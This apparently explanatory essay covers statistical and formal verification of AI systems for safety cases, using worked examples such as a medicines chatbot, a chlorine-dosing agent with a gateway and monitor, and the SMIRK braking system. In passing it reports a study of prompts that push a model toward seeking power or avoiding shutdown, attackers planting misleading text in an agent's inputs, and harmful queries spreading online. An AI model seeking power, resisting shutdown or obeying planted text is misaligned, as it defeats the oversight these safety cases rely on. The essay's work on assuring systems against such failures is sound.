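Someone or something also has to recognise the failures. If the judge misses a fraction *m* of them, a clean record bounds only the failures that the judge would catch, so the developer has to divide the bound by 1 − *m*. A judge that misses 20% turns a bound of 1% into 1.25%, and one that misses 90% turns it into 10%. Recognising failures is often the main obstacle for language models. Running a million questions through a chatbot is far easier than having pharmacists check a million answers. A company that uses another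 model as the judge needs separate evidence of that model's miss rate.

Finally, the system has to stay the same. Littlewood and Strigini argue against keeping the credit for passed tests after fixing the cause of a failure, because the fix can introduce a new fault and there is no limit to how much worse that fault could be. They see no way to gain confidence in the repaired program except to run it for a long time without a failure caused by the fix. Retraining a neural network can change its answers to any input, so the count of passed tests should then restart at zero unless the developer can show that some results still apply.

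### Retesting until the system passes

A developer who decides when to stop after looking at the results can get a good bound for a bad system. Suppose the true failure probability is exactly 1%, the value the developer wants to rule out. A batch of 299 tests has about a 5% chance of containing no failures, which is the risk of error that 95% confidence allows. Now suppose the developer throws away each batch that contains a failure and runs a new one. The chance of at least one clean batch in ten attempts is:

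1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40%

The developer can then report 299 tests without a failure and a confidence level of 95%. The reported test results are accurate, but the procedure would approve this system 40% of the time, so the procedure's real confidence level is about 60%. The same thing happens if the developer makes a repair after each failed batch and none of the repairs works.

Even an innocent-looking extension after a failure makes a test easier to pass. A developer might plan 299 runs, see one failure, look up how many runs are required when one failure is allowed, and extend the test to 473. Either number would be fine if the developer had chosen it in advance. With the option to extend, a system that fails 1% of the time has a 7.6% chance of passing, instead of the permitted 5%.

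Vin and colleagues avoid the problem by fixing the number of tests beforehand. A developer who expects to need several attempts can divide the permitted 5% among them in advance. With ten attempts, each gets 0.5%, and a passing batch must contain 528 tests without a failure instead of 299. This works even if the developer changes the system between attempts. The reviewer needs a dated test plan and a record of every batch, including the failed ones, because a clean final batch doesn't show how many came before it.

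### Reliability models for neural networks

An ordinary test checks a classifier at one point, but says nothing certain about nearby points. Dong and colleagues try to get more from each labelled example by testing the region around it. They divide the possible inputs into small cells, estimate how often inputs in use will fall into each cell, and sample points within the cell to see how often the classifier gets them wrong. If *w*ᵢ is the share of use in cell *i* and λᵢ is the error rate there, the overall probability of misclassification is:

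λ = Σ *w*ᵢλᵢ

The method needs a correct label for every cell. Dong and colleagues rely on the observation that in real image datasets, examples with different labels are some minimum distance apart. If the cells are small enough, every point in a cell should share one label, so one labelled example is enough to label the whole cell.

The first test of this method used an artificial problem in which each input is a point in a square, divided into 62,500 cells. The average error rate across the cells was 0.30%. Weighting the cells by how often inputs fall in them during use raised it to 0.49%, because inputs were more common near the boundary between the two classes, where the classifier made most of its mistakes. The upper bound at 97.5% confidence was barely higher than the estimate.

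That bound looks too optimistic. The classifier's error rate on ordinary test data was 1.8%, almost four times the estimate, and on another artificial dataset the figures were 8% and 0.83%. The two figures should be close if the test data are representative of use, as the method assumes its dataset is. Dong and colleagues attribute the gap to the classifiers' robustness. Another possible cause is that they label cells without examples by a majority vote of the classifier's own answers. This counts its mistakes as correct wherever it is consistently wrong, and the narrow bound allows only for sampling error, not for wrong labels. The paper concedes that the assumption behind the vote is strong if there are regions where the classifier is consistently wrong.

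Images have far too many cells to test them all, so Dong and colleagues compress the images to a handful of features, estimate the operational profile from those, and test a sample of regions. They applied this to a simulated underwater vehicle and a wheeled robot that recognises traffic signs. In the robot, training the network to resist small disturbances cut its average precision from 0.98 to about 0.81, and they conclude that such training can make a system less reliable overall. Reporting only the improved robustness in a safety case would leave out this loss of reliability.

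Bensalem and colleagues propose a two-step method with a wider scope. Engineers first analyse and test the whole system, largely in simulation, to find which component errors matter. They then analyse the machine-learning component in detail and look for a guarantee that its error probability is at most ε, with confidence above 1 − δ. Bensalem and colleagues don't expect a neural network to meet such a guarantee alone, so they pair it with a runtime monitor. The monitor groups the network's past decisions by similarity, draws a box around each group in the space of the network's internal features, and marks each box as good or bad. It accepts a new decision that falls in a good box and rejects one that falls in a bad box.

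The guarantee would combine a bound on the errors within each box with a bound on how often the monitor is wrong about whether an input belongs in the confirmed boxes. Bensalem and colleagues leave this combination to future work and report no experiment, so a safety case can use their design but has no result to cite. The guarantee could also require a lot of data. Showing with 95% confidence per box that the error rate is below 1% in each of 1,000 boxes takes 299,000 correctly classified examples. These should be new examples because the boxes were built around the old ones. Even then, about 50 of the 1,000 bounds could be wrong.

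### Forecasting rare failures of language models

A chatbot that answers a billion queries a day can fail daily in ways that a test of a few thousand queries would probably miss. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to predict such failures from small tests. They use the fact that a language model's answers to the same query vary. The model may refuse a dangerous query in every test and still have a small probability of complying. They call this the query's *elicitation probability*. Testers can estimate it by sampling many answers, or calculate the probability of one specific answer directly from the model.

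Their method extrapolates from how the highest elicitation probability grows with the number of queries. Suppose the worst of 100 queries has a one in 100 million chance of getting a harmful answer, and the worst of 1,000 has a one in 10,000 chance. In powers of ten, the exponent has halved from −8 to −4. The method assumes that the exponent will keep shrinking by the same factor with every tenfold increase in queries, which gives one in 100 for the worst of 10,000 queries and one in ten for the worst of 100,000. In practice, Jones and colleagues fit the trend to the ten highest probabilities in the test set. Extreme value theory, the statistics of maximums, gives some reason to expect this pattern but doesn't guarantee it.

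The main experiment used 100,000 model-written queries about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. It compared forecasts made from 100 to 1,000 of these queries with what happened in sets of 10,000 to 90,000. The models tested were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base versions of both.

| Quantity forecast | Average error of the forecast | Average error of a simpler method |
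|---|---|---|
| Highest elicitation probability | Factor of about 50 | Factor of about 250 |
| Share of queries above a set elicitation probability | Factor of 6 to 7 | Factor of 2,000 to 11,000 |
| Chance of at least one harmful answer, from 1,000 test queries | Factor of about 20 | Factor of about 300 |

The simpler method fits a bell curve to all the test queries after a similar transformation, instead of concentrating on the worst ones. It underestimated the highest probability 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the new method. When Jones and colleagues used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten.

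Most of these results concern the probability of one specific harmful sentence, but a model could give the same information in many other words. In a smaller experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku, Jones and colleagues sampled whole answers and searched them for a telltale keyword. Those forecasts were more accurate, off by a factor of 1.5 on average. They also tested whether any of 100,000 system prompts, the instructions a company gives a model, would lead Claude 3.5 Sonnet to choose options such as seeking power or avoiding shutdown. On questions where no prompt in the test set had made the bad option more likely than not, the forecast of that option's highest probability was off by an average of 14 percentage points. Answers to these multiple-choice questions may not reflect what a model does when it can act freely.

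A factor of 50 is a large error if the forecast is the main support for a safety claim, and the forecasts come without a confidence level, so they can't replace a Clopper-Pearson bound. They are more useful as warnings. If a forecast shows that harmful answers are likely within a million queries, the developer has a reason to fix the model even though it passed every test. Jones and colleagues also suggest updating the forecast with real queries after release, which would show whether the trend is holding.

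### Users who search for failures

Jones and colleagues assume that queries in deployment come from the same source as the test queries, and that attackers don't learn from their attempts. Real attackers do learn, and no random sample of ordinary queries can account for how they adapt.

An attacker can eventually succeed through repeated attempts, even without learning from the failed ones. Suppose a chatbot passes 2,995 tests, and its developer claims at 95% confidence that at most one attack in 1,000 succeeds. If the true rate is one in 1,000, an attacker who makes 2,995 independent attempts, which software can do in an afternoon, has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. The developer's bound is still correct, but it applies to each attempt rather than to the whole series.

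An attacker who adapts does more damage, because the operational profile then depends on the system's weaknesses. Suppose one query in a million gets harmful instructions. A random test of 2,995 queries has a 0.3% chance of including such a query. Once somebody finds one and posts it online, thousands of people can paste it into the chatbot, and the failure rate depends on how popular the post is. The developer sampled correctly from the old profile, but the sample no longer represents the queries the chatbot receives.

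Developers can search for failures by hiring people to attack the system or by using software that optimises the wording of a query. This is a good way to find problems to fix, but the results are harder to interpret as evidence of safety. Jones and colleagues point out that a search can miss failures by looking in the wrong place and can also find some that are too rare to matter in practice.

A developer can still get a statistical bound by sampling attackers instead of queries. If 59 randomly chosen security specialists each spend a week attacking the system independently and none succeeds, the developer can claim with 95% confidence that at most 5% of such specialists would succeed in a week. That claim doesn't cover attackers with more time, better tools or access to each other's results. Even if it holds, up to 500 of 10,000 such specialists could succeed, and any one of them could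 publish the method.

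## How should a developer choose and combine the approaches?

Developers should choose a verification method separately for each claim in the safety case. For the medicines chatbot, a proof suits the approval rule but not the quality of the advice. Developers can narrow the choice by asking seven questions.

### Seven questions about each claim

| Question | Answers that favour an approach | Answers that rule one out |
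|---|---|---|
| How severe is the harm, and what probability is tolerable? | About 1 in 1,000 is tolerable: statistical testing may be enough | Only rates below about 1 in 10,000 are tolerable: statistical testing alone |
| Does a precise specification exist? | Yes: partial proof, or a monitor with explicit rules | No: both of these |
| Does the system divide into parts with known connections? | Yes: compositional verification, and proofs about the simpler parts | No: compositional verification |
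| Can a monitor detect the harm and stop it in time? | Yes: runtime verification | No, or there is no safe fallback: runtime verification |
| Do representative tests exist? | Yes: statistical verification | No: any statistical bound, including one on a monitor's miss rate |
| Will anyone search for failures? | Yes: proofs and rule-based monitors, which also cover inputs that nobody tested | Yes: a bound from randomly sampled tests |
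| How often does the system change? | Often: proofs and monitors that don't depend on the changing part | More often than the developer can repeat the tests: statistical verification |

The table leaves out full formal proof because a developer who can produce one has little need of the table.

One answer can rule out an approach, even if the answers to the other questions favor it. For example, an airbag that inflates by mistake does its damage in a fraction of a second, so a monitor that reacts afterwards can't prevent it, however precise the monitor's rule is.

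Sometimes the answers rule out every approach, as they do for the claim that the chatbot never gives harmful advice to anyone. The company then has to change the claim or the system. It could limit the claim to ordinary patients and test a random sample of their questions. It could also restrict the chatbot to quoting approved leaflets, and a simple program can check that it does.

The tolerable probability determines how much evidence a claim needs. Dong and colleagues suggest requiring an AI system to be at least as safe as the people or conventional system it replaces, and using a fault tree to work out how often each part may fail. On Bloomfield and Rushby's rough scale, which they call speculative, weak assurance supports a failure rate of about one in 1,000, modest assurance one in a million, and strong assurance one in a billion, which airliners need. For risks to human survival, they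 suggest one in a trillion.

They also describe how the mix of evidence should change along this scale. When the stakes are modest, operating experience and statistical tests can provide most of the support, with some analysis to justify their assumptions. As the stakes rise, formal proof and other analysis have to provide more of the support, and tests mainly check their assumptions. If nobody can analyse the system well enough, which is true of many AI systems, the developer has to rely more on runtime monitors and other protective design.

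A developer who can't test for long enough before release can sometimes deploy in stages. If the developer knows only that a system has run for *n* hours without failing, the odds that it will run for another *n* are about even. But if earlier analysis makes the developer 95% sure that the system has no faults, Bloomfield and Rushby calculate that the same record supports about 10*n* more hours. On that basis, 10,000 hours of testing could justify 100,000 hours of limited use in the first year, and a year without failures could justify wider use in the second. They concede that early users bear more risk, and a software update can invalidate the record. The calculation is a form of conservative Bayesian inference, so it needs a well-supported prior, which is hard to get for a neural network.

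### Chlorine at a water plant: an invented example

Suppose a language-model agent sets the chlorine dose at a water plant several times a day, using measurements of the river water and notes from the operators. Too little chlorine leaves germs in the water, and too much can make people ill. (The plant and all its numbers are invented.)

The agent controls the pump through a gateway, a small conventional program that passes on each requested dose unless it exceeds a hard limit. The treated water then spends four hours in a tank, where a separate sensor measures the chlorine. If the reading is outside the safe range, a monitor stops the tank from emptying into the mains and switches the pump to a fixed dose that engineers chose in advance.

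The operator wants the pump never to receive a dose above the hard limit. For wrong doses within the limit, the operator will tolerate badly treated water reaching customers on one day in 10,000, or about one day in 27 years.

The hard limit is a good subject for proof because its specification is a single inequality and the gateway is small. Engineers can prove that the gateway never passes on a dose above the limit, whatever the agent outputs. This matters because an attacker might plant misleading text in the operators' notes. The engineers also have to check that the agent has no other route to the pump.

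Wrong doses within the limit are harder to rule out by proof, because the right dose depends on the water and the agent is far too large for a verifier. The plant has years of river records that can be used to build realistic simulated days, but testing alone would require about 30,000 of these days without an error. At ten minutes each, they would take seven months to run, but the supplier updates the agent every three months. The developer therefore runs a shorter test and adds a monitor, which is practical because the water spends four hours in the tank.

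| Claim | Evidence | Result | What the evidence assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The pump never receives a dose above the hard limit | Proof about the gateway | True for every output of the agent | The limit itself is right, and commands reach the pump only through the gateway |
| The agent rarely sets a wrong dose within the limit | 3,000 simulated days without an error | Errors on at most 0.1% of days, at 95% confidence | Simulated days resemble real ones |
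| The monitor stops the water in time | It catches 300 of 300 errors that engineers inject | It misses at most 1%, at 95% confidence | Injected errors resemble the agent's own |
| The fixed dose is safe | Calculations by the plant's chemists | Safe for a stated range of river water | The river stays within that range |

Compositional verification combines these results. Customers get badly treated water only if the agent makes an error and the monitor misses it, so the bound is 0.1% × 1%, or about one day in 100,000, which is ten times better than the operator requires. Each of the two bounds has 95% confidence, so both hold with at least 90% confidence.

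The weakest assumption is that the injected errors resemble real ones. Engineers might inject doses that are obviously wrong, while the agent's own errors move the chlorine level only slightly outside the safe range. If the monitor misses half of the agent's real errors, the bound becomes 0.1% × 50%, or about one day in 2,000. One such day every five or six years is far too often for the operator.

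Any miss rate up to 10% on real errors keeps the bound within one day in 10,000, so the developer doesn't have to show that the monitor misses only 1%. If the monitor catches all of 29 real errors, that supports a miss rate below 10% at 95% confidence. The current agent made no errors in 3,000 days, so the 29 would have to come from an older version or from unusually difficult simulated days. Even so, they could be better evidence than 300 errors that engineers invented.

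The fallback needs the same scrutiny. If the fixed dose is wrong on 1% of the days when it takes over, the bound doubles to about one day in 50,000. Heavy rain could raise it further, because muddy river water might both cause the agent to make errors and need more chlorine than the fixed dose provides. The monitor also needs its own sensor, since a faulty sensor shared with the agent could cause an error and also hide it from the monitor.

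When the supplier updates the agent, the gateway proof remains valid. But the developer has to repeat the 3,000 simulated days, which takes three weeks, and check whether the new version makes errors that are harder for the monitor to detect.

### Counting unfamiliar conditions and wrong labels

The calculation for the water plant does not account for days unlike any in the simulator. Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues (2022) quantify such gaps in *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety*. In their example, a car uses a neural network to recognise stop signs on public roads in Germany. The developer must show, with 99.99% confidence, that the network misses at most 0.2% of stop signs without anything warning the car. If the network will operate only in the intended conditions, the developer can show this by testing it on 100,000 images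 of stop signs, provided that it misses fewer than 149.

To allow for other conditions and for runtime checks, they derive this bound:

P(missed sign without a warning) ≤ *t*(1 − *o* − *d*) + *o*(1 − *g*)

Here *t* is the upper bound on the network's failure rate from testing, and *o* is the share of use outside the intended conditions, such as a trip to France. A runtime check detects a share *d* of the network's failures, and another check, such as satellite location, detects a share *g* of the out-of-scope use. Nobody has tested the network outside its intended conditions, so the formula assumes that it always fails there.

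Labels in the test data can also be wrong. In the worst case, every wrong label hides a failure, so the developer has to add the share of wrong labels to *t*. Each row of the table below adds one item to the calculation.

| What the calculation includes | Highest *t* allowed, labels all correct | Highest *t* allowed, 0.1% of labels wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Testing only | 0.20% | 0.10% |
| 0.05% of use is out of scope | 0.15% | 0.05% |
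| A runtime check detects at least 30% of failures | 0.21% | 0.11% |
| A location check detects 49.5% of out-of-scope use | 0.25% | 0.15% |

The two runtime checks together raise the allowed failure rate from 0.15% to 0.25%. Wrong labels on one image in 1,000 cancel that gain, so a developer may benefit more from correcting the test data than from building another check.

The example's numbers are slightly inconsistent. Kläs and colleagues get the 30% from a sample of about 200 missed signs, of which the runtime check detected 85. But if a network misses 200 of 100,000 signs, the upper bound on its failure rate is about 0.26%, which is above every limit in the table. A network good enough to pass would have missed fewer signs, leaving a smaller sample for measuring the check. Kläs and colleagues also still claim 99.99% confidence after combining two bounds from tests, although the sum rule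 guarantees only 99.98%. The difference hardly matters here, but combining two 95% bounds would guarantee only 90%.

A bigger weakness is that *o* depends partly on expert judgement. If 0.2% of use were out of scope and undetected, that alone would reach the limit, however well the network performed in tests.

Kläs and colleagues recommend installing learned detectors of unfamiliar inputs but think it questionable to count them in the calculation. To measure how much such a detector catches, a developer would need a representative sample of everything outside the intended conditions, and no such sample exists. A location check is easier to count because the developer can estimate how often cars leave the intended area. Kläs and colleagues also want a separate argument that the risk is as low as reasonably practicable, so that a developer with a lenient limit doesn't stop reducing risk as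 soon as the system meets it.

### When a second argument leg helps

An argument leg is one of several separate lines of argument and evidence that support the same claim. The water plant's bound of one day in 100,000 needs both the simulated days and the injected errors, so they are parts of the same leg.

*Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) discusses another argument that needs all its steps, taken from an AI safety case by Stephen Barrett and colleagues. The claim that a developer will take a dangerous AI function out of service within a week depends on detecting a new kind of cyberattack (48% confidence), revising the safety case in time (81%) and removing the system (56%). Multiplying these gives about 22%. Every extra step of this kind lowers confidence, unlike an extra leg, which a developer adds to raise it.

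Suppose testing makes an engineer 95% sure that a program has no unreachable code, and static analysis, which examines the code without running it, makes her 90% sure. If the two doubts are independent, Bloomfield and Rushby multiply 5% by 10% to get a combined doubt of 0.5%, so she can be 99.5% sure. If she is only 90% sure that the doubts are independent, they multiply 99.5% by 90% and get about 89.5%.

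That last figure is too low, because testing alone gave 95%, and she still has that 95% if the legs overlap completely. Weighting the independent case at 90% and the overlapping case at 10% gives about 99%.

It is harder to decide whether the doubts are independent at all. Bloomfield and Littlewood (2004), in *On the use of diverse arguments to increase confidence in dependability claims*, examine this for two-legged arguments, which developers had already used in real safety cases, including one for the Sizewell B nuclear power station. They separate two sources of doubt in a leg. Let *p* be the probability that its assumptions are false, and α the doubt about the claim that remains even if they are true. If the leg is worthless whenever its assumptions are false, then:

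doubt with one leg ≤ α(1 − *p*) + *p*

For example, if software handles 4,603 demands without a failure, an engineer can be 99% sure that it fails less than once in 1,000 demands, provided the tests were representative and independent. If there is a 1% chance that they weren't, the total doubt rises from 1% to about 2%.

Now suppose there are two similar legs, and let *r* be the probability that the assumptions of both are false:

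doubt with two legs ≤ α(1 − *r*) + *r*

With α and *p* both at 10%, one leg gives 81% confidence. The gain from the second depends on *r*.

| Probability that both legs' assumptions are false | Confidence with two legs |
|---|---|
| 10% (they are always false together) | 81% |
| 5% | 85.5% |
| 1% (the figure for independent assumptions) | 89.1% |
| 0% (they are never false together) | 90% |

Confidence stops at 90% because the formula rests on the cautious assumption that two valid legs are no better than one. If two valid legs made the claim certain and their assumptions were independent, confidence would be 97.2%, but Bloomfield and Littlewood suspect that this is unrealistically optimistic.

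Combining a test with a proof can give more confidence than combining two tests, because a proof whose assumptions are true leaves no doubt about what it proves. In one example, testing alone gives 81% confidence, the proof alone gives 90%, and the two together give 98.1% if their assumptions are independent.

Bloomfield and Littlewood think independence is unlikely. If engineers discover that their tests didn't match real operation, they have reason to suspect that they also misunderstood the requirements when they wrote the specification for the proof. Choosing assumptions that are unlikely to fail together might help, but Bloomfield and Littlewood expect this to require more evidence in each leg. As a warning about diversity in general, they cite a study of physicists' measurements of constants such as the speed of light. Many separate groups checked one another's results for more than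 a century and were still overconfident about their accuracy.

Evidence from one leg can also affect another. If a test finds a fault of a kind that a proof was supposed to rule out, the proof leg is worthless, and the developer is left with only the testing leg, which now includes a failure.

### Shared errors in the specification and the tests

*The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims* (Littlewood and Wright, 2007) studies the combination of a test and a proof in more detail. The claim is again that the software fails less than once in 1,000 demands. The proof depends on the specification being correct, and the testing depends on the oracle, whatever decides whether each test output is right. If the same people produced the specification and the oracle and misunderstood the requirements, both could be wrong.

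A Bayesian network can represent an expert's beliefs as a diagram of uncertain quantities, with probabilities for how each depends on others. In one example, each leg of the safety argument alone leaves a doubt of 12%, and the two together leave 4.5%. That is an improvement, but a smaller one than multiplying the two doubts would suggest, which gives 1.4%.

The dependence between the specification and the oracle can change the remaining doubt by a factor of more than 400. In another example, the expert is 80% sure of the specification, and the proof method makes no mistakes when the specification is correct. The remaining doubt is then 0.022% if the oracle is always right when the specification is wrong, but 9.8% if the oracle is always wrong in that case.

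Passing every test can even lower confidence in a claim. In one of the paper's examples with a testing leg alone, an expert starts out 99.6% sure of the claim, but this confidence falls to 66.8% after the software passes 17,921 tests without a failure. The expert had thought the software was good but not perfect, and would have expected about seven failures in that many tests. The clean record therefore suggests that the test oracle may be missing failures, and the probability that the oracle is faulty rises from 0.6% to 47%.

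In the model, a successful proof can similarly weaken a testing leg if errors in the specification and the oracle are closely enough connected. Littlewood and Wright don't claim that real experts' beliefs would produce such results. Still, a developer whose test record is much better than expected should plant known failures and check whether the oracle detects them.

### One strong leg or several weak ones?

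A developer with a fixed budget might reasonably prefer one thorough line of evidence, or leg, to several shallow ones, because several weak legs can look impressive while all repeating the same evidence. Bloomfield and Rushby calculate that two legs with 49% confidence each could together give anything from 49%, if they overlap completely, to 98%, if each removes doubts that the other leaves. Five legs with 50% each would give about 97% if they were independent but only 50% if they overlapped completely. One leg with a well-supported 95% is therefore safer than five weak legs whose overlap is unknown.

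Dividing evidence into more pieces can also inflate the calculated confidence. Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway, two critics of such calculations, consider a method that averages the confidence in different parts of an argument. Two parts at 95% and 50% average 72.5%. If someone divides the strong part into ten smaller ones and still gives each 95%, the average rises to 90.9% without any new evidence. Bloomfield and Rushby reply that a tenth of a test campaign deserves less confidence than the whole campaign. They are right, but the assessor has to lower the figures accordingly. Bloomfield and Rushby also require a logical review before anyone calculates a number, and this review should reject an argument that has an unsupported part.

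A second leg is useful because more evidence of the same kind can't remove doubt about the first leg's assumptions. In Bloomfield and Littlewood's testing leg, α and *p* are both 10% and the total doubt is 19%. Doubling the number of failure-free tests reduces α to about 1% and the total to 10.9%. Further testing can't bring the total below 10%, because it doesn't change *p*.

Suppose the developer instead adds a fairly weak proof leg, with a 30% chance that its assumptions are false. If the two legs' assumptions are independent, the doubt falls to 5.7%, about half of what would remain after doubling the tests. But if the proof's assumptions are false whenever the tests' are, the doubt is 12%, and running more tests would have been slightly better.

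So it makes sense to strengthen one leg until most of its remaining doubt is about its assumptions, then spend the rest of the budget on a leg with different assumptions. At the water plant, another 3,000 simulated days would use the same simulator as the first 3,000. The developer could instead let the agent propose doses at the real plant for a month while a person sets the actual doses. Thirty days without an error would show only that the error rate is below about 10%, but the trial could reveal a common mistake that the simulator had hidden. The two legs would still share an assumption if the same chemist decided which doses were right in both, so a second chemist should judge the agent's proposed doses at the plant.

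## What must the written justification cover?

A safety case can contain good evidence without explaining why the developer chose that kind of evidence. The University of York's *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) is one attempt to get developers to write down their reasons. It divides the work of assuring a machine-learning component into six stages, each ending with an argument template for the developer to fill in.

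### The AMLAS template for verification

The top claim in the verification template is that the component meets one safety requirement. Developers must support this claim with testing, formal verification or both, and write a justification, J5.1, explaining why they chose those methods. If they use formal verification, they must also write J5.2, which explains why the formal property captures what the requirement means.

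This translation is easy to get wrong. In one AMLAS example, a car has to identify pedestrians at a crossing in their correct position. For the neural network, this becomes a rule that every box it draws around a pedestrian is at most 10% larger in any dimension than the smallest box that fits. A network that draws no boxes satisfies the rule. An engineer who proved only that the network satisfies this rule would have to explain in J5.2 what covers the pedestrians it misses.

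AMLAS also requires verification to be independent of development, because developers who can see the verification data tend to fix those particular cases instead of improving the network in general. The degree of independence depends on the stakes. A developer might use data from a different hospital, or give verification to a separate team or organisation. A verification log records how the developer kept the verification data separate, which tests or proof techniques the verifiers used, and why.

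Hawkins and colleagues include two claims in their template but give no guidance on how to support them. Anyone who relies on tests has to show that the test platform is representative of the real one, and anyone who relies on a proof has to show that the formal model matches the network and its surroundings. The omission is serious because the drone and TaxiNet results depended heavily on claims of this kind.

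### Later York guidance on test platforms and formal models

The journal version of AMLAS, *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025), keeps both claims and fills part of the first gap. Developers must now check that differences between the expected and the actual hardware or software don't break the safety requirements. For example, if a small computer in a car needs a compressed version of the network, with its weights stored less precisely, the developer has to repeat the verification on that computer. This check doesn't cover differences between a simulated road and a real one.

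York's guidance for whole autonomous systems, *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026), goes further. The July 2026 revision of its verification stage requires developers to write a verification plan that gives the required result of each test and justifies the test environment as representative of real operation. For proofs, the plan must justify every assumption and simplification in the formal model. SACE also advises developers to use formal methods with caution and combine them with testing, whereas AMLAS accepts a proof alone.

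The York guidance now shows developers where to put the missing arguments, but it doesn't specify how closely a model must match the real system. The SACE template cites the plan as evidence that the formal model is accurate. A plan can contain good reasons, but a reviewer should also want measurements that compare the model with the real system.

No single threshold would suit every model. The Centre for Assuring Autonomy's *2.7 Using simulation* points out that a simulation of a car's sensors has to match raw sensor data closely, but doesn't need a detailed model of how the car moves. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) offer a more general test in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*. They use the philosopher Catherine Elgin's idea of a "felicitous falsehood", a simplification that is strictly false but true enough for the decision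 being made. They want developers to list and defend each such simplification.

In some cases the developer can calculate what "true enough" means. In the model from the earlier braking example, a car travelling at 20 metres per second loses exactly 8 metres per second every second. Real brakes are less regular, but the car has 28 metres left when it starts braking, so it stops in time if its deceleration averages at least 20² / (2 × 28), or about 7.1 metres per second every second. Engineers can test the brakes against that figure, and the developer can state in the safety case how wrong the model would have to be before the conclusion failed.

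Developers also have to say what their test data are for. Paterson and colleagues want the verification data to contain more than the usual share of difficult cases, such as signs in fog. But according to *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026), normal and critical situations should appear in the tests as often as they do in use. Both approaches are sensible, but they suit different claims. Adding difficult cases is better for finding weaknesses, while matching the frequencies in use is better for estimating a failure rate.

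### SMIRK's case for testing alone

SMIRK is an emergency braking system for a simulated car. When its radar detects something on a collision course, a neural network called YOLOv5 classifies it as a pedestrian or not. A second network, the out-of-distribution detector, rejects images that look unlike the training data. In *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), Borg, Henriksson and colleagues followed AMLAS to write a complete safety case for the pedestrian-recognition component and published it with the software.

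AMLAS would have allowed them to use formal verification, but they relied on testing alone. Their reason is that testing is much more mature than formal verification for networks like SMIRK's. They tested it on 208,884 simulated images that they had kept out of training:

| Requirement | Limit | YOLOv5 alone | With the detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct detections within 80 metres | At least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
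| Missed pedestrians within 50 metres | At most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False detections within 80 metres | At most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Five-frame sequences with two or more misses, within 80 metres | At most 3% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

YOLOv5 alone exceeds the limit on false detections, which could make the car brake for a traffic cone. Adding the detector brings them within the limit, but it also rejects 2,762 pedestrians that YOLOv5 had found. Borg and colleagues conclude that the combined system meets every requirement, and they check children separately because YOLOv5 performs worst on them.

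Judging by their own counts, they should have checked men as well. All 2,762 rejected pedestrians were within 50 metres of the car, and 2,546 were men. If the nearby images contained about as many men as women, the combined system missed more than 8% of nearby men, above the 7% limit. The average doesn't show this because the detector rejected only 13 women and 203 children. The cause may be trivial, such as one simulated man who looked unlike anyone in the training images, but the safety case should explain it.

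In 2022, the maturity of testing was a fair reason not to attempt a proof about the whole network. It isn't enough to justify testing alone, because it explains why one kind of evidence is missing without showing that the remaining evidence is sufficient. It also describes a whole field, so a reviewer can't learn from it which properties, if any, the team tried to prove.

A smaller proof might have been possible. Paterson and colleagues agree that formal methods can't yet handle many industrial networks, but they sketch how a developer could use them on a road-sign detector from the same YOLO family. The tool DeepCert would look for the amount of fog below which no image in the verification set gets the wrong label. This example shows the kind of proof that a developer should either attempt or give a specific reason for skipping. The graph in the example is only illustrative, so it isn't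 evidence that such a proof would succeed on SMIRK.

More testing of the same kind wouldn't have helped SMIRK much either, because all the images came from a simulator. Borg and colleagues warn that this particularly limits the value of the images without pedestrians, which showed simple objects such as cones and pyramids. The results support a claim about simulated pedestrians, which is reasonable for a research demonstration. A car maker would need a separate argument, with real images, before using the results to support a claim about real people.

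### Assurance 2.0 and the search for defeaters

AMLAS specifies which claims developers should make. Assurance 2.0, Bloomfield and Rushby's method for safety cases in general, focuses more on how to check the reasoning. Barrett and colleagues divide this check into a positive view (the argument for the claim), a negative view (the doubts about it) and a view of the remaining risk.

In the positive view, every inference needs an explicit reason, which Bloomfield and Rushby call a side-claim. At the water plant, the developer infers that customers are safe because the agent rarely makes errors and the monitor catches most of them. The side-claim is that a wrong dose can reach customers only if both fail. Writing this down makes it easier to notice that the fixed dose could also be wrong.

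For the negative view, the team looks for defeaters, the rebuttals and undercutting challenges that Hawkins also wants developers to find. Each defeater should be specific enough to check, such as "The simulator has no days on which heavy rain muddies the river" rather than "The simulator might be inaccurate." The team then either records why the doubt is unfounded or changes the system, the claim or the argument. The team aims for what Bloomfield and Rushby call *indefeasible* confidence, which means it has looked hard enough to believe that no new information would overturn the conclusion.

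Some doubts remain because resolving them would take too much time or money. The team keeps these in the safety case as residual doubts, with an estimate of the risk and a reason for accepting it. Deleting them would make the document look stronger, but later engineers could not tell that the doubts had existed.

### Weighing evidence

Assurance 2.0 also requires evidence to distinguish between a claim and its negation. A test that a bad system would pass as easily as a good one tells a reviewer almost nothing, however many times the system passes. Philosophers have proposed several measures of this. A common one, from John Kemeny and Paul Oppenheim in 1952, compares the probability of the evidence *E* if the claim *C* is true with its probability if *C* is false:

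weight = [P(*E* | *C*) − P(*E* | not *C*)] / [P(*E* | *C*) + P(*E* | not *C*)]

The weight is 1 if the evidence could occur only when the claim is true, 0 if it is equally likely either way, and negative if it is more likely when the claim is false.

Take the claim that the water plant's monitor misses at most 10% of the agent's own errors. The monitor caught all 300 injected errors, but suppose they were so obvious that even a poor monitor would probably have caught them all. An engineer might estimate the probability of this result as 95% if the claim is true and 80% if it is false, which gives a weight of (0.95 − 0.80) / (0.95 + 0.80), or about 0.09.

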